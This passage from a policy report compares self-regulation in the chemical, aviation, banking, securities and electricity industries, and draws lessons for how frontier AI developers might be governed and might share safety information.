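Subtracting the non-members' change removes whatever affected everyone, such as a new regulation or a recession. In the published version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) applied this method to 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, again using instruments for the choice to join. They found no statistically significant effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found no significant effect.

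There is no good evidence that outside audits fixed Responsible Care. The studies don't prove that audits were useless, since a small benefit could be hidden by random variation in the data. Members also had three years' notice, and any that cleaned up in 2003 or 2004 would make the change after 2005 look smaller. There is some favourable evidence from ISO 14001, the international standard on which the ACC modelled its certification. In their draft, Vidovic and colleagues judged two studies of it the most systematic, and both found that certified plants cut their emissions more than others did. Certification may work better when firms choose it than when an association requires it of all members, though firms that choose it may already be planning to improve.

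Andrew King has been more positive about what followed his research. His *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, cites a federal report that credits his work with Lenox for helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The research may well have helped bring the auditors in, but the later data do not show that the program achieved its promise on emissions or accidents.

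### What the emissions data miss

When the press reported the early findings, the industry replied that they described a programme it had already replaced. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry cited its new management system, a compulsory security programme with outside verification, and praise for Responsible Care at that year's World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg. The point about the new management system was fair, although the certification studies later undercut it.

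The industry has a better defence in its safety record, since the same two economists who found more pollution also found fewer accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a drop of 69.3%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, the estimate was only 0.66. The larger estimate is hard to trust because the same method gave an even larger drop, of 5.75 per 100 plants, for what should be a narrower class of accidents. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year. The benefit may not have lasted. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between members and non-members for 1995 to 2010, and suggested that either the gains came early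 or the rest of the industry had caught up.

Responsible Care also changed how firms dealt with outsiders. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized members in 1995. Some companies said the programme had merely made them write down what they already did, while others called it a whole new way of thinking. Almost all had involved more employees in community relations, and all 16 had begun to audit the safety of the carriers that moved their products. These are the firms' own accounts, but the distributors' complaints about constant inspections support the claim about audits.

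Responsible Care may have done more to reduce accidents than pollution because accidents threatened the industry's shared reputation, which the programme was meant to protect. An explosion makes the news and damages every chemical company's reputation, whereas routine emissions mostly go unnoticed. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one firm's accident did to other chemical firms grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry formed its self-regulatory programme. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by influencing public perceptions instead of fixing the underlying problem.

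### Voluntary pledges by AI developers

The safety frameworks of AI developers resemble the early Responsible Care codes in that each firm sets its own targets and judges its own progress. The chemical industry's record gives little reason to expect that such pledges will reduce harm by themselves, or that adding an auditor will be enough. What the auditor examines matters more than whether there is one. An auditor who confirms that a developer has a written procedure for testing biological risk is doing roughly what the ACC's auditors do, whereas rerunning the test on the finished model would measure the result. Accreditation can show that an auditor is competent to do either job, but somebody still has to require that the test be rerun.

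Measuring whether AI pledges work will also be harder, because there is no record for frontier models comparable to the one King and Lenox used. They had ten years of compulsory figures for members and non-members, in what they called one of America's most measured industries. ARI has pointed to developers that retreated from their safety commitments, but that doesn't show whether firms that made commitments behaved better than firms that made none. An outsider could at least copy the 1992 telephone survey by asking every developer for the documents its framework says it will produce, and publishing the answers.

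The accident figures are somewhat encouraging, because the catastrophes that most worry frontier developers resemble explosions more than routine emissions. A developer has strong reasons of its own to prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which also alarmed its rivals. It has less reason to prevent errors that hurt patients or borrowers one at a time and that nobody traces back to the model.

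## Aviation and banking: sharing safety and security data

In 1997, American airlines joined with aircraft makers, unions and the government to start the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which works out why airliners crash, chooses remedies and asks its members to adopt them. CAST is a federation because membership and remedies are voluntary and it has no penalties of its own. Unlike Responsible Care, it tells its members exactly what to change. The risk of dying on an American airliner fell steeply in CAST's first decade.

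### Choosing what to fix

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission then set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. An article by Robert Matthews in AeroSafety World (2007) describes how the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) pursued this goal. Matthews took part in the effort as an analyst at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

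Each member sent senior officials with the authority to commit it to specific actions. They started with the types of accident that killed the most people, including "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. A team of analysts took ten well-documented crashes of this type, traced the chain of events in each, and looked for a remedy at every point where something had gone wrong. It found 106 possible remedies and scored each for effectiveness. A second team asked whether the remedies were feasible, affordable, quick enough and acceptable to the public, and whether the industry could adopt them without waiting for a long regulatory process. It reduced the list to eight projects, each with a plan that named who would do what, by when and at what cost.

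A permanent team ranks the projects from all the accident types against each other. It gives each past accident *i* a weight *wᵢ* for its severity and estimates the share *eᵢ* of that accident's risk that a project would remove. In essence, the project's value is

*R* = Σ*wᵢeᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*.

Suppose there were only two past accidents, weighted 1 and 0.25. A project that removes 60% of the risk of the first and does nothing about the second scores 0.6/1.25, or 48%. A project that removes all the risk of the second but does nothing about the first scores 20%, so it ranks lower.

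By October 2007 CAST had developed 65 projects and completed 40. Its analysts estimated that CAST had removed 73% of the risk, a little short of the target. They put the cost at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from fewer accidents at more than $670 million a year. Most members needed no threat because the returns were so high, as with the five developers once shared software had cut the cost of a test to 0.8.

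### How much of the fall was CAST's?

The 73% comes from the model above, which estimates how much of the risk in past accidents the projects would have removed. The better-known figure is the fall in fatality risk itself, which the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) puts at 83% between 1998 and 2008. NHTSA (2016), the road-safety regulator, credited CAST alone with that fall. The FAA is more careful and also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities, as does MITRE (2021), a non-profit research organisation that works for the FAA. Luck may also have helped, because CAST started after an unusually bad run of crashes and some improvement was likely anyway.

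Private flying, a rough comparison, has a similar joint body of government and industry, but Flying's *Have FAA/Industry Safety Efforts Worked?* reports no significant improvement in its fatal accidents. Private and airline flying differ in many ways, so this doesn't isolate CAST's effect, but it suggests that joint analysis of accidents isn't enough. Nobody can retrain all the country's private pilots in a new procedure the way an airline can retrain its own.

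CAST also has a regulator among its members. FAA inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and an airline that hasn't may face closer surveillance. An airline can decline a particular remedy but can't easily ignore the problem. CAST very probably deserves a good share of the credit, since its remedies addressed the specific causes of past crashes, but FAA oversight helped, and a federation of AI developers would lack that help without a regulator.

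### Flight data that nobody can use for punishment

As crashes became rarer, CAST needed to learn from flights that landed safely. Since about 2007 it has relied on the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which combines airlines' flight-recorder data and staff reports with the FAA's radar data. According to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the federal accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

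If a pilot descends too low, corrects the mistake and reports it, a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept the report. It will refuse if the pilot reported too late, acted on purpose or was grossly negligent, or if the event appears to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. Once the committee accepts the report, nobody may use it to discipline the pilot, and federal rules protect it from public disclosure. MITRE then removes identifying details from the data it receives, combines the data with that of other airlines and looks for patterns. In October 2026 the FAA issued an order to protect certain safety information that industry groups share (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

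It matters that MITRE is neither an airline nor a regulator, because an airline might not trust a rival or the regulator with a record of its pilots' mistakes. Airlines and manufacturers can use the confidential data only if they contribute some themselves, which discourages free riding. Even the accident investigators need the ASIAS executive board's permission for each request, and again before publishing what they receive.

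The FAA gives an example of what pooled data can reveal. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots when they fly too close to the ground. Voluntary reports showed that it sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to take it less seriously. A single airline might have attributed this to a few badly tuned units. ASIAS analysts identified the conditions that caused the false alarms, CAST adopted two remedies, and reports of false alarms fell.

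### The near misses before the Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the Potomac River that ran close to the approach to runway 33.

Evidence of the danger was already in the data. After the crash, ASIAS told the NTSB that helicopters and commercial airplanes near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these encounters they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Pilots had also filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters there between February 2020 and October 2024. (The matching numbers are a coincidence.)

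The figure of 15,214 encounters makes the danger look more obvious than it was. Those encounters were 1.6% of the airport's commercial operations in that period, and they include cases where one pilot could see the other aircraft and had agreed to keep clear. However, that arrangement was less reliable than it seemed, since the helicopter crew had twice told the controller that they had the jet in sight.

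By one common measure, the airport looked safer than average. Airliners have a collision-avoidance system that issues instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Near Reagan National, it issued them 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide. But to avoid false alarms, the system does not issue these instructions below 900 feet during descent, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The system still gives milder warnings at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport were not set up to record them for ASIAS. AI developers could make the same mistake by pooling results from a test that their most dangerous models always pass.

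*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chairwoman's testimony to Congress, explains why nobody acted. The FAA had most of the relevant data, but it had no standard definition of "too close" and did not use its radar records to track these encounters. One of its programs flagged 874 potentially risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the reviewers looked mainly for broken rules and classed none of them as a near mid-air collision.

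The operators knew less. PSA took part in ASIAS, but its data took three to six months to come back, and it had no access to the FAA's proximity measures. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or ask the FAA for data. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off alarms in airliners' cockpits. One changed its procedures as soon as it found out, which suggests that telling the others might have helped.

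The controllers at the airport's tower understood the danger best but could not remove it themselves. After a near collision at almost the same spot in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or eliminating that stretch of Route 4. The group repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA hadn't adopted it. They also asked the FAA to mark the risky areas on the helicopter chart as "hotspots". The FAA refused, partly because it used that word for hazards on the ground.

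The NTSB's case summary, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, lists the lack of effective data sharing only as a contributing factor. It lists the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to act on data and recommendations among the causes. The FAA had the data and the authority to move the route, so more sharing would not have been enough unless someone was also responsible for acting on the data. The board recommended a standard definition of a close encounter, a public database of such encounters, and prompt notice to everyone involved in one. AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reported in November that safety gaps remained in the airport's airspace 21 months after the collision.

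Removing names from reports also has a drawback. An analyst who sees only combined data can spot a pattern but can't call the helicopter unit that caused last night's alarm. In an older confidential reporting system run by NASA, experts deal with this by screening each report for critical hazards and alerting the people concerned before removing the identifying details. The Frontier Model Forum could do the same with jailbreak reports. It could also ask every member that receives a serious warning to say how it responded, which would require no penalties.

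### How banks warn each other

Banks share security data through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit that the industry founded in 1999, a year after a presidential directive encouraged private companies to create such centres. Its members include banks, insurers, brokers and payment companies in dozens of countries, and larger firms pay higher dues. Members exchange the internet addresses that attackers use, samples of malicious software and fraudulent emails, newly found weaknesses and advice on defence. A colour label on each item shows how widely recipients may share it, from red (only the people who received it) to clear (anyone). A bank that fears embarrassment can submit a report anonymously.

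The exchange is most useful when attackers hit similar targets one after another. In September 2012 attackers began flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic, a few banks at a time, and FS-ISAC raised its threat level to "high". A bank that had already been hit could describe the traffic, and the next bank could set its filters before it was attacked.

It is much harder to show how many losses the centre has prevented overall, because an attack that fails after a warning often leaves no trace. Comparing members with non-members has the same weakness as in the chemical industry, since firms choose whether to join. Banks keep paying their dues, which is some evidence that they find the warnings useful, though membership may also help them look diligent to their supervisors.

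Contributions are uneven because members differ in what they can detect. A global bank with hundreds of security analysts will find new attacks, while a small-town bank with two computer staff will mostly receive warnings from others. This imbalance can be acceptable, because sharing a warning with another bank takes little extra effort and the large bank benefits if its smaller partners stay secure. But it leaves the exchange dependent on a few contributors. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the volume of data shared through a federal scheme for automatically passing on threat data had fallen by more than 90% in two years, largely because one major contributor had stopped sharing. ASIAS is less exposed to this risk because flight recorders collect much of its data automatically, whereas somebody at a bank has to write the warning and get a lawyer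 to approve it.

### The law that protects the sharers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators" (information that identifies an attack or a security weakness), as long as they follow the Act's rules. For example, they must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act also exempts such sharing between private companies from antitrust law, but they still may not use it to fix prices. Information that companies give the government is exempt from public-records requests and keeps any legal privilege it had, and the Act limits how regulators can use it against them.

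The Act protects some of what AI developers want to share much better than the rest. It plainly covers the network addresses of hackers who are stealing a model's parameters. Its coverage of jailbreaks is less certain, because a jailbreak may get a model to misbehave without breaking into any computer. A warning that a new model can help someone make a biological weapon probably falls outside the Act altogether, because it has little to do with computer security.

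Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. For the next six weeks, companies had no legal protection for sharing, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). On 12 November Congress renewed the Act until 30 January 2026 (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It lapsed again for a few days before a spending law of 3 February extended it to the end of September. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that this extension was retroactive to the original expiry date. A company that kept sharing during the gaps was therefore covered in the end, but its lawyers couldn't have known that at the time.

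In early December 2026 the Act was in force only until 11 December, under another stopgap (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend it to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle was Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the responsible committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that he would accept a long-term renewal only with an added provision on speech. A federation whose legal protection expires every few months will struggle to persuade cautious members to share anything sensitive.

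### The AI centre that has not opened

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber director were to create it. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued for using the existing centres instead. As the IT industry's own centre, IT-ISAC had an obvious interest in that outcome, but a bank that already belongs to FS-ISAC might well prefer to watch one channel rather than two for the same attack.

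In February 2026 a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency described the AI-ISAC as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). As far as the public record shows, the center had not opened by early December.

In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about security flaws, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). On 12 November a White House AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, EconoTimes reported in *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The federal cybersecurity agency has no visible part in the task force, and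 experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that its absence could hamper work with the companies that run essential services.

Legal protection is a problem here too. The Department of Homeland Security has set up a new council, ANCHOR-CI, where companies and officials can discuss threats, but Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that the council lacks its predecessor's liability protection. Health-ISAC's security chief warned that companies had relied on that protection to speak candidly.

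Deployers could probably join an AI-ISAC, because the Action Plan called for it to serve critical infrastructure, which includes banks, hospitals and power companies. But nobody has published membership rules. For now, a bank can use FS-ISAC, a hospital can use Health-ISAC, and some deployers may take part in the White House's group. All of these deal mainly with attacks, so none is an obvious place for a hospital to warn others that its AI system misses tumours because it works badly on older scanners.

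## Securities and electricity: industry bodies backed by law

Congress gave two private self-regulatory organisations (SROs), one in the securities industry and one in electricity, the power to order their members to make changes, and put a federal agency over each. The bodies through which airlines and banks share data have no such power. The securities SRO, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), polices stockbrokers. It is the model for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, though the Authority's founders now plan to do without the federal supervisor.

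### How FINRA polices brokers

A firm that trades securities for the American public must belong to FINRA, and its brokers must register with it. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983, according to *FINRA Under Fire*, an overview by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends clients in securities cases. FINRA now oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people, as FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) shows.

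FINRA can discipline people who control a broker even if they have not registered with it. Eric Smith controlled a company that owned a FINRA broker, and he had the broker's staff sell bonds using documents containing false statements. FINRA barred him from the industry and ordered him to repay $130,000. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld FINRA's authority over him, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). An AI law could likewise cover a laboratory's parent company or founder.

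FINRA writes rules for its members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes two tracks for rule changes. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC also requires that most of FINRA's directors be independent of the industry.

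Fees, mostly from members, pay for all this. In 2025 FINRA had operating revenue of $1.66 billion, after rebates of $150 million to members, and expenses of $1.72 billion. FINRA (2026) assumes no income from fines in its budget, so it doesn't need fines to pay its staff. Its revenue is about $520,000 per member firm, almost the same as the Frontier Model Forum's $500,000, but FINRA has over 500 times as many members, and most are far smaller than Google or Microsoft.

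In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of firms, about three for every ten members. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations opened for a specific cause. Anyone it punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. The table combines the annual report with FINRA's *Key Statistics* for earlier years.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
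|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
| Restitution ordered ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 | 17.1 |

FINRA expelled 20 firms and barred 1,289 people in six years. It can remove a dishonest broker or executive while the firm keeps serving its customers. This power would be useful to an AI body, which could hardly expel one of five leading developers but might bar an executive who had hidden a test result.

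FINRA's fines would matter less to an AI developer. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported a law firm's count that put the fines at $75 million in 2025, up from $59 million in 2024, although disciplinary actions fell 22% to 431. Only two fines were $5 million or more, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. A company that spends billions on one model would barely notice a fine of that size, so an AI body would need either much larger fines or the power to delay a release.

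### The missing odd eighths

In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), ran the market and policed the dealers. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 heavily traded stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8.

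If every dealer quotes prices only in even eighths of a dollar, the best prices at which an investor can buy and sell must be at least 25 cents apart. With a 25-cent gap, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at once would lose $250 to the dealers, twice what she would lose with a gap of 12.5 cents.

Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar on 27 May, and that the average gap between buying and selling prices fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers followed on the next trading day.

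Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, disputed that the dealers had colluded and pointed instead to "preference trading", in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer whatever price that dealer is quoting. A dealer then gains little by quoting a better price. This may well explain some of the wide gaps, but it does not easily explain why they narrowed so fast, since the economics of trading Microsoft shares had not changed overnight.

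The SEC's investigation (1996) also supports the collusion explanation. It found that dealers treated the practice as a professional norm and sometimes enforced it through intimidation. Several traders testified that senior colleagues had trained them to follow it. NASD had known of the practice since at least 1990 but had not investigated it properly. NASD had also been lax with dealers who refused to honour their quotes or reported their trades late.

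The Justice Department sued the dealers for price fixing, and in 1998, 37 brokerages settled investors' claims for $1.03 billion. The SEC required NASD to put more members of the public on its board. From January 1997, new rules also added the prices that dealers posted on private electronic networks to Nasdaq's public quotes (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003). That made it harder for dealers to show the public a worse price than they offered elsewhere. Despite these reforms, the SEC again criticised NASD's oversight of Nasdaq in 2005.

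NASD failed here because the wide gaps made money for the dealers, so its members had little reason to complain. Investors paid for the gaps but had no vote in NASD. Nuclear utilities had the opposite incentive, because one operator's carelessness threatened all the others. An industry body is therefore likely to act against conduct that hurts its other members, but it needs an outside supervisor for conduct that profits them all. In AI, for example, developers might all interpret a safety threshold loosely, which would speed up everyone's launches.

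A supervisor can fail too. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member of NASD and then FINRA while he ran an enormous Ponzi scheme, paying old clients with new clients' money, until his arrest in December 2008. The fraud was in his advisory business, which was largely outside FINRA's authority, but the SEC did have authority over it and also missed the fraud despite repeated warnings. According to Thomas, FINRA responded by creating a whistleblower office. Such an office is sensible for any inspecting body, since insiders also revealed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom.

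### The constitutional limit

Under the US Constitution's private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give governmental power to a private body unless the government supervises how the body uses it. FINRA can't avoid this requirement by claiming to be part of the government, because the Constitution would then require a public official to appoint its more powerful officers, and FINRA appoints its own hearing officers.

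Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, used both arguments against FINRA. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and ordered it to stop and to repay more than $2.3 million. A year later FINRA decided that Alpine had broken the order more than 35,000 times, charging customers over $4 million in unreasonable fees, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. FINRA began a fast-track case to expel the firm, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it.

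In November 2024, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. According to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because it would force the firm to close, and a later review could not undo the damage. The ruling was preliminary and narrow, though one of the three judges would have stopped FINRA's entire fast-track case against Alpine.

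The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. On the same day, FINRA proposed a rule change that would let the SEC review such expulsions before they take effect. In April 2026, a district judge dismissed the rest of Alpine's suit, holding that FINRA is a private entity subordinate to the SEC. She also ruled that Alpine's claim to a jury trial belonged in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

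The right to a jury is now the more serious threat to FINRA. In 2024, in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose certain penalties for fraud in its own tribunal, because the accused had a right to a jury. Eric Smith made the same argument against FINRA, but too late. Two of the three judges in his case still wrote that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury. One of them also asked whether Congress can make brokers give up that right as a condition of doing business, now that FINRA membership is compulsory. Two more brokers sued FINRA in Delaware in April 2026 (InvestmentNews, *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution*, 2026).

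For now, a private body with legal powers can write rules, inspect firms and punish them, as long as a government agency can overrule it. It cannot safely put a firm out of business before the agency reviews the decision. This is awkward for AI, where a body might have to stop a dangerous model within hours. The law could require the agency to keep an official on call to confirm or reverse emergency orders the same day.

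### How the grid's voluntary rules became law

A fault on one electric utility's lines can cut off another's customers hundreds of miles away. After the 1965 Northeast blackout, utilities set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write common standards, which they followed voluntarily for more than 30 years.

A blackout on 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators from the two countries traced it to an Ohio utility that had let trees grow into its power lines and had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules. Draft bills for compulsory rules had existed since 1998 (First and Faugust, 2025, *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*), but Congress passed one only after the blackout, as part of the Energy Policy Act of August 2005.

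NERC prepared for the law before it passed. In November 2004 it rewrote its policies as 90 measurable standards, called "Version 0", which took effect on a voluntary basis in April 2005, according to a NERC timeline. The Act then made compliance compulsory and put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in charge. FERC chose NERC as the official standards body. NERC writes and enforces the standards, while FERC approves them, can ask for new ones and can enforce compliance itself. The first compulsory standards came into force in June 2007.

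Nobody can say with confidence how much more reliable the grid became as a result. Before 2007 utilities had no general duty to report violations, so the number of violations since then has no baseline. Large blackouts are a better measure of what the public cares about, but they are too rare. First and Faugust could still describe the 2003 blackout as the worst in US history in May 2025, nearly 18 years after the standards became compulsory. But the two great northeastern blackouts were 38 years apart. If one strikes every 38 years on average, the chance of getting through 18 years without one is

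*e*^(−18/38) ≈ 0.62.

Such a quiet period was therefore more likely than not even if the compulsory standards had no effect. Power Magazine's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?* asked whether the benefits justified the cost of compliance, and warned that standards alone were not enough as threats to the grid changed. The standards very probably help, since they address the kinds of failure that caused the 2003 blackout, but there is no estimate of their effect comparable to those economists made for Responsible Care.

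NERC turned general policies into standards that an inspector could check, let utilities try them, and only then attached penalties. AI developers could follow the same order with their safety frameworks, so that tested standards would be ready if Congress acted.

### Two proposals for AI

Mark Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, proposed in April 2026 that Congress turn the Frontier Model Forum into a self-regulatory organization. A new agency would supervise it as the SEC supervises FINRA. Congress would set thresholds, perhaps for computing power, revenue and research spending, and every AI company above them would have to join and pay fees. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Developers would also lend researchers to the committees that write the audit rules.

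In Thomas's example, a developer's new model scores above a set threshold on the Forum's test of biological risk. The developer must run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results are inadequate, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the developer, and in an extreme case could bar the firm from operating. The agency could also have the power to sue if the Forum failed to act, which is the protection investors needed when NASD ignored the odd eighths.

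In the five-developer example, a firm that quit got 4 while those that stayed got 2, so members had a reason to leave. A voluntary body can't stop them. Thomas's law would make membership compulsory, so members could not leave, and a sixth American developer could not gain a head start by staying out. Chinese developers still could, because anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad, whereas a foreign broker needs permission to trade with the American public.

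In an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Christopher Covino made a similar case with NERC as the model. He proposed that Congress let an industry body, built on the Forum and on developers' existing commitments, write and enforce standards under a technically competent agency. He mainly objected that American policy was heading towards rules for deployers but none for developers, which he compared to regulating drivers but not carmakers. He thought developers would prefer the status quo but might eventually accept self-regulation as the lesser of two evils.

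The two plans have similar structures, but Thomas's is much more detailed. It leaves open how to keep the Forum's confidential exchange of warnings separate from its new power to punish. A neutral organisation could take over the exchange, much as MITRE handles the airlines' data.

### A dozen powerful members

Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, compared with FINRA's 3,200. He sees the smaller number as an advantage because an agency can watch each firm closely, whereas Madoff was able to hide among thousands of brokers.

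But a small membership makes it harder to find anyone impartial. FINRA uses people from member firms to help judge some disciplinary cases, and among 3,200 firms it can find a judge who doesn't compete with the accused. In a body of twelve developers, every judge from a member firm would work for a rival. If each of the twelve also had a board seat, an independent majority would take 13 outside directors and a board of 25. Having the members share a few seats would be simpler, though a developer without one would trust the body less.

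Unspoken agreements are also easier to keep among a few firms. Dozens of Nasdaq dealers avoided odd-eighth quotes for years until two outside economists noticed the pattern in public price data. Outsiders have no such data on how developers test their models. To allow the same kind of check, an AI law would have to give independent researchers access to test records.

These members would also be much more powerful than brokers or utilities. Thomas acknowledges this and asks for strong independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. It is doubtful that the agency would stay willing. Covino noted that Republicans and the industry had supported a bill for a similar body for water utilities, but he put small water utilities and technology giants "in different leagues" in their influence over legislators. Developers could also fight in court. Alpine, a small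 broker, kept its constitutional case going for three and a half years, and a large developer could pay for many such cases at once.

Thomas argues that an SRO is nevertheless the most politically realistic option, because safety advocates would get binding rules and the industry would help write them. Events since April have weakened his case. The White House's draft order for a public-private regulator stalled, and by December the three serious bills in Congress all relied on a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The bargain he describes may still appeal to legislators if those bills stall too.

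He is less worried that large firms would write rules to keep out small ones, since anyone building a frontier model already spends billions and can afford to comply. That is true of paperwork and tests, but an open-weight developer cannot obey some rules however much it spends, such as a duty to withdraw a model after release.

### Rules that keep up

FINRA's two tracks look well suited to AI, because an industry body could replace an outdated test within days, while Congress would need years. Thomas would put updates to benchmarks and evaluation methods on the fast track and let the agency suspend them afterwards.

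A seemingly small technical update can decide whether a model is released. Suppose developers must add safeguards to any model that scores above 50% on a test of biological risk. A new model scores 60%, and the industry body raises the threshold to 70%, arguing that the test has become too easy. The change frees the developer from the rule, and the model could be on sale before the agency has reviewed the new threshold. If the model's parameters are public by then, reversing the change would come too late. The law could address this by letting stricter rules take effect at once and making looser ones wait for the agency's approval.

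Starting such a body would also take time. NERC had 90 written standards and decades of experience when the Energy Policy Act passed, and the first compulsory standards still took 22 months to come into force. At that pace, a law that Congress passed in December 2026 would produce its first binding AI standard in October 2028.

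## Health care: putting AI developers and hospitals in one coalition

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is an American non-profit whose members include both the companies that build medical AI and the hospitals that buy it. FINRA's members are all brokers, and the Frontier Model Forum's members all build or host frontier models, so neither includes its members' customers. CHAI's founders hoped developers and deployers together could find out whether an AI system works before it reaches patients. Their main plan, a national network of testing laboratories, collapsed in early 2025, and CHAI now mostly publishes advice.

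### What each side cannot see

A hospital that buys an AI model usually doesn't know which patients' records the developer used to build it or how the developer tested it. The developer usually doesn't see what then happens to the hospital's patients. *The Missing Layer*, by fathomai, describes this as a gap between the system as built and the system as deployed, with nobody able to see the whole system.

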